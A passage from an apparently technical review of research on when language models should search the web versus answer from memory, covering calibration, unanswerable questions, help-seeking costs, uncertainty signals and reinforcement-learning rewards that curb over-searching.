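| Model | ECE without → with search | Brier without → with search | Ceiling with search |
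|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.31 | 0.154 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.33 | 0.253 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.29 | 0.093 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.41 | 0.132 |

All four models exceed the ceiling on both measures, though Haiku's ECE barely does. Sonnet 4.6 is the most extreme case. Its wrong answers make up 13.2% of the total, so they can contribute at most 0.132 to its Brier score of 0.41. The other 0.278 would have to come from right answers given with about 43% confidence, which would be severe underconfidence.

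The outcome tables imply lower accuracies, which would raise the ceiling enough to allow GPT-5's ECE but none of the Brier scores. Either the models were underconfident on many answers or the calculations contain an error. Searching may still inflate confidence, for instance if a model treats any retrieved page as confirmation, but we can't conclude that from this table.

The finding that search improves accuracy on stable facts is better supported. Haiku 4.5's figures are consistent and show a 33-point gain, and in the outcome tables for all four models, search corrected far more answers than it spoiled.

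### Why search rates vary so much

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast on 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts, such as which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms, and 200 about details from news articles published after training. Each model searched on only 2 of the 200 well-known facts (1%), but on 90% to 92% of the news questions. In Kale's test, the same version of GPT-5-mini searched on 78% of the stable facts.

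Question difficulty probably explains much of the difference. From memory, GPT-5-mini answered 99% of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's well-known questions correctly but only 52% of Kale's stable ones, so searching more often on the latter made sense. Wording may also matter, since Kale's stable questions all refer to a date or period, whereas only one of the 200 well-known questions contains a time cue such as a year or the word "recent".

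Such cues made a clear difference on the news questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model from −1 to 1, mainly rewarding it for searching and then answering correctly. GPT-5-mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a cue but 0.57 to 0.58 on those without one. Kale's questions about changed facts use words like "currently", so models may skip needed searches more often when users ask about such facts without a cue.

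Mistral Small made the opposite mistake. It searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, although it got 38 of those 39 right. On 90 of the other 152, it chose "not enough information", so it apparently detected the gap in its knowledge but did not search. Wu and colleagues likewise found that whether a model indicates it needs help does not reliably predict whether it calls a tool. The prompt may have contributed, because it told Mistral Small to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know. Because of a programming error, GPT-5-mini never received that instruction.

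Models also differ when they receive identical requests. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent 1,000 real users' opening messages to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web in response to 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash 58%, Grok-4.3 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 83%. The system prompt explains some of the difference. When o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, received GPT-5.3-chat's search instructions, its search rate fell from 63% to 48%. That was still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's rate, so most of the difference comes from the models.

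More searching did not reliably produce better answers. Amani and colleagues reran the messages that had led to a search, this time with search disabled, and had other models rate both sets of answers for factuality on a five-point scale. With search, the score rose from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, and by about half a point or more for Grok and DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched most, and its score fell from 3.41 to 3.29, although its answers became more complete. The raters came from the same provider as the model they rated, so the scores are unsuitable for ranking the models.

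Answers to messages for which a model did not search scored even higher. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are quite good at recognizing when they don't need to search. However, they did not test those messages with search, so the scores may be higher only because the messages were easier.

### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no answer for a search to find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University (2026) studied these with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. These ask about unknown facts (who won the 2030 World Cup), contain a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay) or leave out necessary information (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state). The researchers matched them with answerable questions of similar length and topic, such as how many cubs a tiger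 has.

Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without a search engine covering Wikipedia. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. They report that correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, although their nine results without search average 53.6%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, caused most of the drop, as its abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. A larger problem is that most models tried to answer about half of the unanswerable questions even without search.

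Xie and colleagues combine cost and correctness into one measure, tokens per correctness (TPC):

TPC = total cost ÷ number of correct responses

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

A response is correct if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one. Suppose a model without search reads 100 tokens and writes 100 per question, and is correct half the time. Its cost is 125, and dividing that by the share of correct responses gives a TPC of 250. With one search, it reads 1,200 tokens, writes 200 and is correct 60% of the time. Its cost rises to 1,000 and its TPC to 1,667.

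The search in this example may well be worthwhile, even though Xie and colleagues treat a rising TPC as a sign of over-searching. It adds the equivalent of 875 tokens and 0.1 correct responses per question, or 8,750 tokens for each additional correct response. Whether that is too many depends on the value of a correct response, which TPC doesn't measure.

The weight of 500 per search is also questionable. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini. At those prices, a search costs as much as 8,333 output tokens. A weight of 500 would suit a model priced at $10 per million output tokens.

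An experiment with o4-mini is better evidence of waste because it shows what additional searches achieved. Allowing up to three searches instead of none raised overall accuracy from 57.4% to 60.9%. Allowing up to 19 lowered it slightly to 60.1%, while TPC roughly doubled from 4,661 to 9,120. Xie and colleagues don't explain why these TPC values are several times higher than the 1,020 they report elsewhere for o4-mini with up to ten searches, so the increase is more informative than the values themselves.

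They also cut short the search sequences of six models on questions with a correct outcome, to find the smallest number of searches that would have sufficed. The models made 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than necessary, but only about one extra search for every four questions.

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of poor search results by replacing Wikipedia with a collection of general web pages from which they had removed Wikipedia's content. TPC rose 3.6-fold, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.3 points and abstention barely changed.

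The content of the search results mattered more for abstention. When all the relevant passages seemed to support some answer to an unanswerable question, models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. When all of them indicated that the question had no answer, models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. Passages indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved, since people seldom write about what nobody knows. The questions themselves may explain part of the difference in abstention, because questions that pages describe as unanswerable may also be easier to recognize as unanswerable.

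Earlier turns in a conversation also affected abstention. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, while its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly after a series of unanswerable ones. TPC rose with the length of the conversation in both cases.

Xie and colleagues then tried four remedies on six models, none of which required training.

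| Remedy | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show it examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Have it first assess whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add passages stating that the question has no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

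Showing the models examples raised their scores by 13.2 points on unanswerable questions and lowered them by 1.8 on answerable ones. If both kinds of correct response are equally valuable, the examples help overall when more than 12% of the questions are unanswerable. The added passages helped less, possibly because they ranked too low in the search results.

The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI shut down o4-mini in October 2026. The exact rates may not apply to current models, but the remedies are easy to test on them.

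### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

When the cost of help is explicit, models often ignore it. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a model could answer or consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point from either source, and consulting the expert cost a fixed fee plus a charge for waiting. The prompt stated these costs and the expert's accuracy. Asking for help therefore pays if:

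the model's chance of being right < expert's accuracy − fee − waiting charge

When the penalty for waiting was highest, at 1.5 points, a model scored at most −0.5 points if it asked the expert for help and got a right answer, and 0 if it answered wrongly on its own. The models still asked for help on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

They were also largely unaffected by the expert's stated accuracy. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. All seven models asked more often when they were less confident, but they hardly responded to the other two quantities in the rule, the quality of the help and its price.

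The models could compare numbers accurately. In a separate test without knowledge questions, all seven picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when given the accuracies and costs, they chose the better option only 59% to 69% of the time. This rose to between 83% and 99.7% when the prompt stated both expected scores. However, adding the same information to real questions made the models' own answers less accurate.

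The setup differs from web search in ways that may exaggerate the problem. The expert was hypothetical, and the models could not work out the sum before choosing because the researchers turned off their reasoning mode and took the decision from the first token. A wider test covered 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and varied the response format. At the highest charge, 28 of the models clearly asked for help more than 5% of the time, and 16 did so more than half the time.

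Fine-tuning three of the models cut the points they lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%, but their decisions became less consistent across conditions in which help had the same expected score.

You et al. also tested having a separate program decide when to consult an expert. Eight models answered trivia questions with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the expert, and the program applied the rule above, adjusted for any charge on answering alone. Averaged over conditions that included very high charges, the program earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models earned when they chose for themselves. It did about as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question, so the gain came mostly from accounting for the charges rather than from knowing which questions the model would get wrong.

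## How can a model tell, before searching, that it does not know?

Before a search, nobody can check whether the model's answer from memory is right, so the decision to search has to be based on indirect signs of uncertainty. Four such signs work without retraining the model.

| Signal | How to compute it | Added cost | Works on closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low token probability | Read the probability the model gave to each token of a draft answer | Little beyond the draft | Only if the provider returns the probabilities |
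| Disagreement | Ask for several answers and compare them | One more answer per sample | Yes |
| Activations | Train a small classifier on the numbers inside the network | Training questions with known outcomes, then very little | Only for the provider |
| Verbalized confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | One short response | Yes |

Used this way, all four estimate the model's accuracy from memory. The cost rule also needs its accuracy with search.

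### How often models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Models may decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers are wrong.

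In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the test, reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at 4% in their best settings. These figures are not directly comparable with September's because an October revision removed questions that had become too easy.

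Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12% of questions wrong. This means that it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

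These guesses don't prove that the models had no sign of doubt, since a model can be unsure and answer anyway.

### Low token probabilities

As a model writes, it computes a probability for every possible next token. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents FLARE, a method that uses these probabilities to decide when to search. The model drafts its next sentence and keeps it if every token's probability is above a threshold. Otherwise, FLARE searches and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in its input.

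FLARE also uses the draft as the search query. If the model wrongly writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania instead of the University of Delaware, searching for that sentence may return misleading pages. FLARE therefore deletes the low-probability tokens from the query or turns them into a question. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, deleting them raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0%. A single search at the start, using the original question, gave 39.4%.

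Raising the threshold triggers more searches, but the extra searches eventually stop helping. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy leveled off once about 60% of sentences triggered a search. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need common sense, accuracy fell when more than half of sentences triggered a search.

FLARE searches when the least probable token in a sentence falls below a threshold, so longer sentences are more likely to trigger a search. If each token had an independent 2% chance of falling below the threshold, a sentence of 20 tokens would trigger a search 33% of the time and one of 40 tokens 55% of the time. A token can also be improbable merely because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, which can trigger an unnecessary search. Missing a necessary search is more dangerous, and this can happen when the model gives a high probability to a false name.

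The method also needs token probabilities, which users of closed models may not be able to get. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) could not get usable ones for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 through the service they used in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

If a model gives different answers to the same question, such as Houston, Nashville and New Orleans, it probably doesn't know the answer. The simplest way to check for this is to sample several answers and measure how similar their wording is. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) tested this and 34 other methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using 500 questions from each of six datasets.

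Similarity between a model's sampled answers predicted whether it could answer from memory with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.74, depending on the question set. Mean entropy, which averages the model's uncertainty about each token in an answer, reached 0.62 to 0.74. Sampling therefore had no clear advantage over token probabilities, though it can be used on closed models.

More elaborate comparisons can do worse. Rowen, another of the methods, checks whether answers agree across English and Chinese or across different models. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.51, about the same as chance, and it took 29 to 80 model calls per question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, however, presents this kind of agreement as a more robust signal than asking the model whether it knows.

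The simpler methods reportedly needed at most two calls. But the figure for each is almost exactly one plus the share of questions that triggered a search, so all the samples seem to be counted as a single call, which understates the computation that sampling requires.

Checking whether answers disagree also misses errors that the model repeats. A model that says "Houston" every time looks certain even if the correct answer is McComb. This may partly explain why accuracy fell when Ning and colleagues searched only after two answers disagreed.

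### Reading and changing activations

Wu and colleagues' need classifiers used a model's hidden state, or activations. SeaKR, one of the methods Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested, also relies on the model's internal states. Its AUROC for identifying which questions the model knew was 0.78 on TriviaQA but 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which is worse than chance.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that the activations of Gemma 3 27B contain information about correctness that is missing from its output. A classifier on the activations just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the probability the model gave its chosen answer.

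Larger models don't necessarily have better self-knowledge. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.89 across six model families. On one set of questions, a model with 7 billion weights reached 0.78 and one with 72 billion reached 0.81. With 200 questions per test, that difference could easily be chance, though much larger models could still do better.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether models act on their confidence. They gave Gemma multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and recorded its activations on 25 questions where it strongly favored an answer over abstaining and 25 where it barely did. They took the difference between the average activations of the two groups as a "confidence" direction, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed hardest toward low confidence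 and on 7.0% when they pushed hardest toward high confidence.

This is strong evidence that the direction affects abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents certainty in general. The researchers built the direction from the contrast between answering and abstaining, so it may partly encode a preference for one of those actions.

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to seek advice from a more knowledgeable model whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o did so more often as the threshold rose or its confidence fell. But at a threshold of 46%, it still asked for advice half the time when its corrected confidence was 80%, well above the threshold. Models can use their confidence to decide when to get help, but a developer can't assume that a model will follow a threshold in the prompt exactly.

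### Searching below a confidence threshold

Verbalized confidence is the easiest signal to get from a closed model. Sah and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, a program retrieved up to five passages and the model answered again; otherwise, the provisional answer stood. The researchers chose each model's threshold on separate questions, then tested it on 500 questions from each of six question sets.

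| Policy | Average score | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Retrieve below the threshold | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

The score measures word overlap with the expected answer. The threshold policy scored highest and used 20% fewer passages than always retrieving, but it used 28% more tokens because the model first had to write a provisional answer.

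The small gain in score may have nothing to do with the threshold. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-5.5 was below its threshold on every question, so it retrieved every time under both policies. The threshold policy still scored 0.015 higher, almost as much as its average advantage of 0.016. Differences in prompting or random variation must have produced that gain.

A fairer test reuses the answers the researchers had already collected from never retrieving and always retrieving, and varies only which of the two is used for each question. In this test, Gemini scored 0.500 while retrieving for 63% of questions, matching its score when it always retrieved. Retrieving for a random 63% would have scored about 0.48, so Gemini's confidence helped it skip searches it didn't need.

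That confidence was still far too high to use as the probability that an answer was correct. Gemini's confidence averaged 0.875, but only 37.5% of its answers exactly matched the expected ones. Exact matching is a strict test, so it probably exaggerates the gap. Across all three models, low confidence was a weak predictor of whether retrieval would improve the score (AUROC 0.63).

### Calibrate-Then-Act

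If a model's stated confidence is too high but generally higher when the model is right, a program can learn how often the model is right at each stated value. Ding and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts.

They first asked the model how confident it was that it could answer each question from memory. They then used isotonic regression to compare its stated confidence with the outcomes on held-out questions. This method finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as stated confidence rises. Suppose equal numbers of answers at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence turn out to be right 10%, 22%, 18% and 35% of the time. Accuracy falls between 70% and 80%, so isotonic regression assigns both levels their average, 20%. The four stated levels therefore become 10%, 20%, 20% and 35%.

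This correction reduced the ECE from 0.618 to 0.029. It can't make the confidence better at separating known from unknown questions, because it keeps the values in the same order, apart from creating ties.

Finally, the researchers put the corrected probability into the prompt, along with the expected accuracy after retrieval and the cost. The cost was a discount: a right answer earned 1 without retrieval, but only between 0.10 and 0.65 with it. The model should retrieve if:

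discount × accuracy with retrieval > accuracy from memory

Always retrieving gave 57.8% accuracy, so with a discount factor of 0.5, retrieving is worth 0.5 × 0.578, or about 0.29. A model with a 20% chance of being right from memory should therefore retrieve. If it trusted its stated 80% confidence instead, it would never retrieve in this experiment, because even the largest discount factor, 0.65, makes retrieving worth only 0.38.

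| Method | How often it retrieved | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, reasoning off | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Prompt only, reasoning on | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

With the corrected probabilities, the model retrieved more often when retrieval reduced the reward slightly and less often when it reduced the reward a lot. Without them, it adapted only weakly to the size of the reduction. However, the corrected probabilities raised the reward by only 0.01. A program given only the two average accuracies would earn about 0.26 by applying the rule to each discount. The model achieved most of its improvement over that program by reasoning without the corrected probabilities.

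A simpler game suggests that Qwen3-8B can do the necessary reasoning when it is given the probabilities. The model had to find a prize in one of three boxes, and could either pay to check a box or guess. It followed the best strategy in 94% of games with reasoning on but only 20% with it off. That fits You and colleagues' finding that models compared costs poorly, since their study had turned reasoning off.

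Ding and colleagues argue that end-to-end reinforcement learning would struggle to teach the same correction, because long training on a question set is more likely to make a model memorize facts than systematically adjust its confidence. This is plausible, but they report no reinforcement learning results for PopQA. Their evidence comes from a coding task in which an agent could test a file's format or run its code immediately. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always tested first, whatever the costs, and earned a reward of 0.259. An agent that also received format probabilities from a separate predictor adapted to the costs and earned 0.268. These experiments rewarded success and low cost, so they don't show what happens when training rewards accurate confidence directly.

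### Does better calibration lead to better decisions?

Changing when an agent searches usually changes what it reads and what it answers, so it is hard to tell how much the decision rule contributed. Chhikara (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* by fixing the evidence in advance. For each question, three models each gave an answer and a confidence before seeing any passages, and again after each of three fixed batches. A program then replayed these records twice, once with the raw confidence and once after isotonic correction. Both replays used the same recorded answers and passages, so any difference between them came from the confidence values.

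Both versions accepted the current answer if its confidence was at least 0.7, and otherwise retrieved the next batch. If confidence was still below 0.7 after the third batch, they gave no answer. Each cell below shows the result with raw confidence, then with corrected confidence.

| Model and question set | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered | Share answered | Retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
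| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 42.1% → 46.3% | 42.1% → 83.1% | 100% → 55.7% | 0.07 → 2.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 70.7% → 78.7% | 70.9% → 89.0% | 99.6% → 88.5% | 0.44 → 1.43 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 60.9% → 75.9% | 60.9% → 79.9% | 99.9% → 95.0% | 0.42 → 1.40 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 15.9% → 3.3% | 15.9% → 45.5% | 99.7% → 7.3% | 0.26 → 2.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 45.6% → 28.9% | 49.9% → 80.3% | 91.4% → 36.0% | 1.16 → 2.59 |
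| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 41.7% → 38.8% | 43.7% → 59.5% | 95.4% → 65.3% | 1.10 → 2.14 |

Correcting the confidence made the accepted answers more accurate in every case, but the models retrieved more often and answered fewer questions. They still answered more questions correctly overall on HotpotQA, but fewer on MuSiQue, which is a harder set.

Whether the MuSiQue decisions were worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For GPT-OSS-120B, the correction reduced right answers by 16.7 points and wrong answers by 38.7 points. Ignoring the cost of retrieval, this is an improvement if the harm of a wrong answer is more than 0.43 times the benefit of a right one. The threshold is 0.16 for Mistral and 0.11 for Qwen.

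The corrected rule still worked poorly for Mistral. On MuSiQue, it used nearly all the available retrievals and then withheld almost every answer, although answering every question after three retrievals would have been correct 54.9% of the time.

Part of the problem is that Chhikara fitted the correction only to answers from memory. Before retrieval, it reduced Mistral's ECE from 0.442 to 0.025. After the third batch, Mistral's answers were much better, but the correction still adjusted the model's confidence as if it had retrieved nothing, which raised ECE from 0.154 to 0.230. The correction also raised ECE for the other two models at that stage. An agent that retrieves repeatedly needs a correction for each stage.

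Even a perfect correction would not estimate how much the next batch would help. The fixed batches also included passages known to support the answer, so retrieval was probably more useful here than it would be on the live web.

### Why a threshold can fail on new questions

The same confidence can correspond to different accuracies on different question sets. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, Gemini skipped retrieval only when its stated confidence was 1.0. On TriviaQA, it skipped retrieval for 81% of questions and scored 0.765, compared with 0.742 when it always retrieved. On Natural Questions, it skipped retrieval for 55% and scored 0.368, compared with 0.415 when it always retrieved. Raising the threshold couldn't prevent the loss on Natural Questions, because 1.0 is the maximum confidence.

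Thresholds don't carry over between models either. With the threshold at 1.0, Gemini retrieved for 63% of questions and GPT-5.5 for 98.5%, because GPT-5.5 rarely reported complete certainty.

A single confidence threshold for searching can fail even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, because the accuracy of search varies too. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests, always retrieving gave 61% accuracy on TriviaQA and 41% on HotpotQA. Suppose those figures applied to every question in each set, and the model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly from memory. Searching would raise that chance by 11 points on TriviaQA and lower it by 9 on HotpotQA. Ignoring the time and compute a search takes, the model should therefore search when its confidence is below 61% on TriviaQA and below 41% on HotpotQA.

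When Moskvoretskii and colleagues tuned their triggers on one question set and used them on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. The triggers became worse at detecting what the model knew, but they also tended to search more often, which limits the loss of accuracy and reduces the savings from skipping searches. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss that the trigger no longer worked properly.

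## How are models trained to choose between memory and search?

A model rewarded only for right answers learns to search almost every time, as Search-R1 did. Researchers have tried to correct this by penalizing searches, by making the reward depend on what the model knows, and by training the decision to search as a separate skill. These methods cut the number of searches by roughly a quarter to a half compared with Search-R1. It is harder to tell how much of the reduction comes from models recognizing what they know, rather than searching less regardless of what they know.

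### Why rewarding only correctness leads to over-searching

If a model gets a question right with or without a search, every attempt earns the same reward, so GRPO doesn't teach it to skip the search. When searching helps, attempts that search succeed more often, so training makes searching more likely. Because the same weights handle both kinds of question, the model also searches more often on questions it could have answered from memory.

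Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SAAS*. Within 50 training steps, the model searched in almost every attempt. It also got worse at stopping, and by the end about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. In their tests, a Search-R1 model with 7 billion weights searched on 82.8% of the questions it could answer from memory.

### A fee for each search

The simplest remedy is to subtract a small fee λ for each search:

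reward = 1 − λ × number of searches if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

Suppose a model would be right with probability p from memory and q after one search. Searching gives a higher expected reward if q × (1 − λ) > p. With q = 0.8 and λ = 0.05, the model should search whenever its accuracy from memory is below 76%. This is close to the cost rule, except that a search before a wrong answer carries no penalty.

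OTC (optimal tool call), a 2025 method, uses a nonlinear penalty for searching. It multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor that depends on m, the number of searches, and on the fewest searches the model has needed to answer that question correctly during training. If the model has answered correctly without searching, the factor is 1 when it doesn't search and cos(πm ÷ (2m + c)) when it does, where c is a constant. With c = 4, the reward is multiplied by 0.87 after one search, 0.71 after two and 0.59 after three. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that the fewest searches needed is a shifting baseline, because it comes from the attempts of a model that is still changing.

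Lin and colleagues tested the simple search penalty, which they consider conceptually equivalent to OTC, on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights. With λ = 0.05, the model averaged 0.77 searches per question with 33.2% accuracy, compared with 1.64 searches and 38.1% accuracy for Search-R1.

At λ = 0.05, the model trained with the search penalty scores lower than Search-R1 even when the penalty is counted. Multiplying each model's accuracy by its average discount gives a reward of about 0.32 for the penalty-trained model and 0.35 for Search-R1. At λ = 0.25, the penalty-trained model scores higher, at about 0.27 compared with 0.22. One possible reason for the failure at λ = 0.05 is that the training questions were too easy. They were chosen so that the untrained model could usually answer half of them from memory, whereas it could answer only about a fifth of the test questions.

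GRPO may also make a small search penalty act like a large one. Suppose all four attempts at a question are right, two with one search and two without. At λ = 0.05, the rewards are 0.95, 0.95, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.975 and their standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are −1 for searching and +1 for not searching. Two wrong and two right answers would produce the same advantages, so on questions like this, training discourages a search as strongly as a wrong answer. A penalty of 0.25 would have the same effect as one of 0.05. This fits the experiment, in which raising λ from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the average number of searches only from 0.77 to 0.67.

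Penalizing searches can also destabilize training. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty, the number of searches fell sharply and training collapsed around step 250. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also says that aggressive penalties can make training unstable and lower performance. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that OTC lost accuracy on math problems, by 14.2% in one case.

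### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

A flat fee discourages necessary and unnecessary searches alike. IKEA, which Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, adds a small reward for searching when the model fails:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 + 0.2 × (1 − searches ÷ maximum searches) |
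| Wrong answer after searching | 0.05 |
| Wrong answer without searching | 0 |
| Incorrect format | −1 |

Lin and colleagues report bonuses of 0.2 and 0.05 for the original method. With a maximum of three searches, a right answer earns 1.2 from memory and 1.13 after one search. If one search gives a 60% chance of being right, the model should search when its chance of being right from memory is below 58%. Even if searching cannot produce a right answer, the model should search when that chance is below about 4%, because a failed search earns 0.05. A plain penalty for searching would give it no reason to search in that case.

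Huang and colleagues also trained the model on equal numbers of easy and hard questions. They had the model answer each question several times from memory, and counted the question as easy if at least one answer was right and hard otherwise. They argue that a model trained only on easy questions would learn never to search, while one trained only on hard questions would learn always to search.

On a test set with the same balance, IKEA raised the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 45.0% to 50.1% and cut its searches from 1.85 to 0.91 per question. This model did search more on hard questions than on easy ones, averaging 0.89 searches compared with 0.59 on Natural Questions.

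The 3-billion-weight model apparently did not learn to choose between memory and search. It averaged 1.00 searches on easy Natural Questions and 1.02 on hard ones, with the same figures on PopQA. Its 35% cut in searches seems to come from stopping after one search rather than relying on memory. When Lin and colleagues retrained IKEA with the original settings, their model skipped the search on only 8% of the questions it could answer from memory. More intensive training raised this to between 53% and 60%, depending on which of their tables is used.

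In SAAS, the training itself checks what the model knows. The model attempts each question several times without search and several times with it, and the results determine the penalty:

| Right answers without search | Right answers with search | Penalty on a fully right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least two | Any number | α for every search |
| None | At least one | α for every search beyond the fewest that led to a right answer |
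| Any other combination | | None |

Here α is a fixed weight, and the penalty is subtracted from a score for how closely the answer matches the expected one. Tang and colleagues repeat the check throughout training because the knowledge boundary moves. In one of their runs, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. They also apply the penalty only after accuracy stops improving, so that the model first learns to search well.

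Both choices improved accuracy. The full method gave a 3-billion-weight model 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question. Accuracy was 42.8% with labels from the untrained model and 40.9% when the penalty applied from the start, although the model searched less in the latter case. The 7-billion-weight version still couldn't tell precisely when it needed to search. It searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, though this was far below Search-R1's 82.8%. The penalty for extra searches can also discourage careful attempts, because if one attempt succeeds through a lucky guess after a single search, the method penalizes more careful attempts that used two.

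*SEM* (Sha, Cui and Wang, 2025) has the model write a provisional answer before it decides whether to search. If that answer is good enough, the model earns a score only if it stops without searching. Otherwise it must search, and its score is that of its second answer. The training data mixes MuSiQue, whose questions usually require a search, with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that models can mostly answer from memory.

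After SEM training, a 7-billion-weight model searched on 97.5% of HotpotQA questions and 1.8% of MMLU questions. The two sets look so different that the model could get these results by recognizing the type of question, without judging whether it knew the answer. Tang and colleagues found that the same base model could answer 28.3% of HotpotQA questions from memory. If it could still do so after SEM training, it searched on at least nine in ten of the HotpotQA questions it could have answered from memory. A better test would mix known and unknown questions of the same type.

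### Using the model's own certainty

The reward can also depend on the model's certainty. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes β-GRPO, in which a correct answer earns a reward of 1 only if the model either didn't search or gave every token in its search queries a probability above 0.4.

Training with this reward from scratch failed, so the researchers started from a trained Search-R1 model. Compared with ordinary further training, β-GRPO raised average accuracy from 30.9% to 34.4%. Over-searching fell only slightly, from 21.1% of search steps to 19.9%. Under-searching, measured as the error rate in steps without a search, fell from 42.0% to 34.7%.

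Token probabilities show how sure the model is of a query's wording, not whether it needs the search. A model can get high probabilities simply by copying the question. In the researchers' example, the question is "In what Country is Sul America Esporte Clube in?" and the query repeats it almost word for word, with a confidence of 0.99. The search was useful there, but copying would also produce high confidence for a question the model could already answer.

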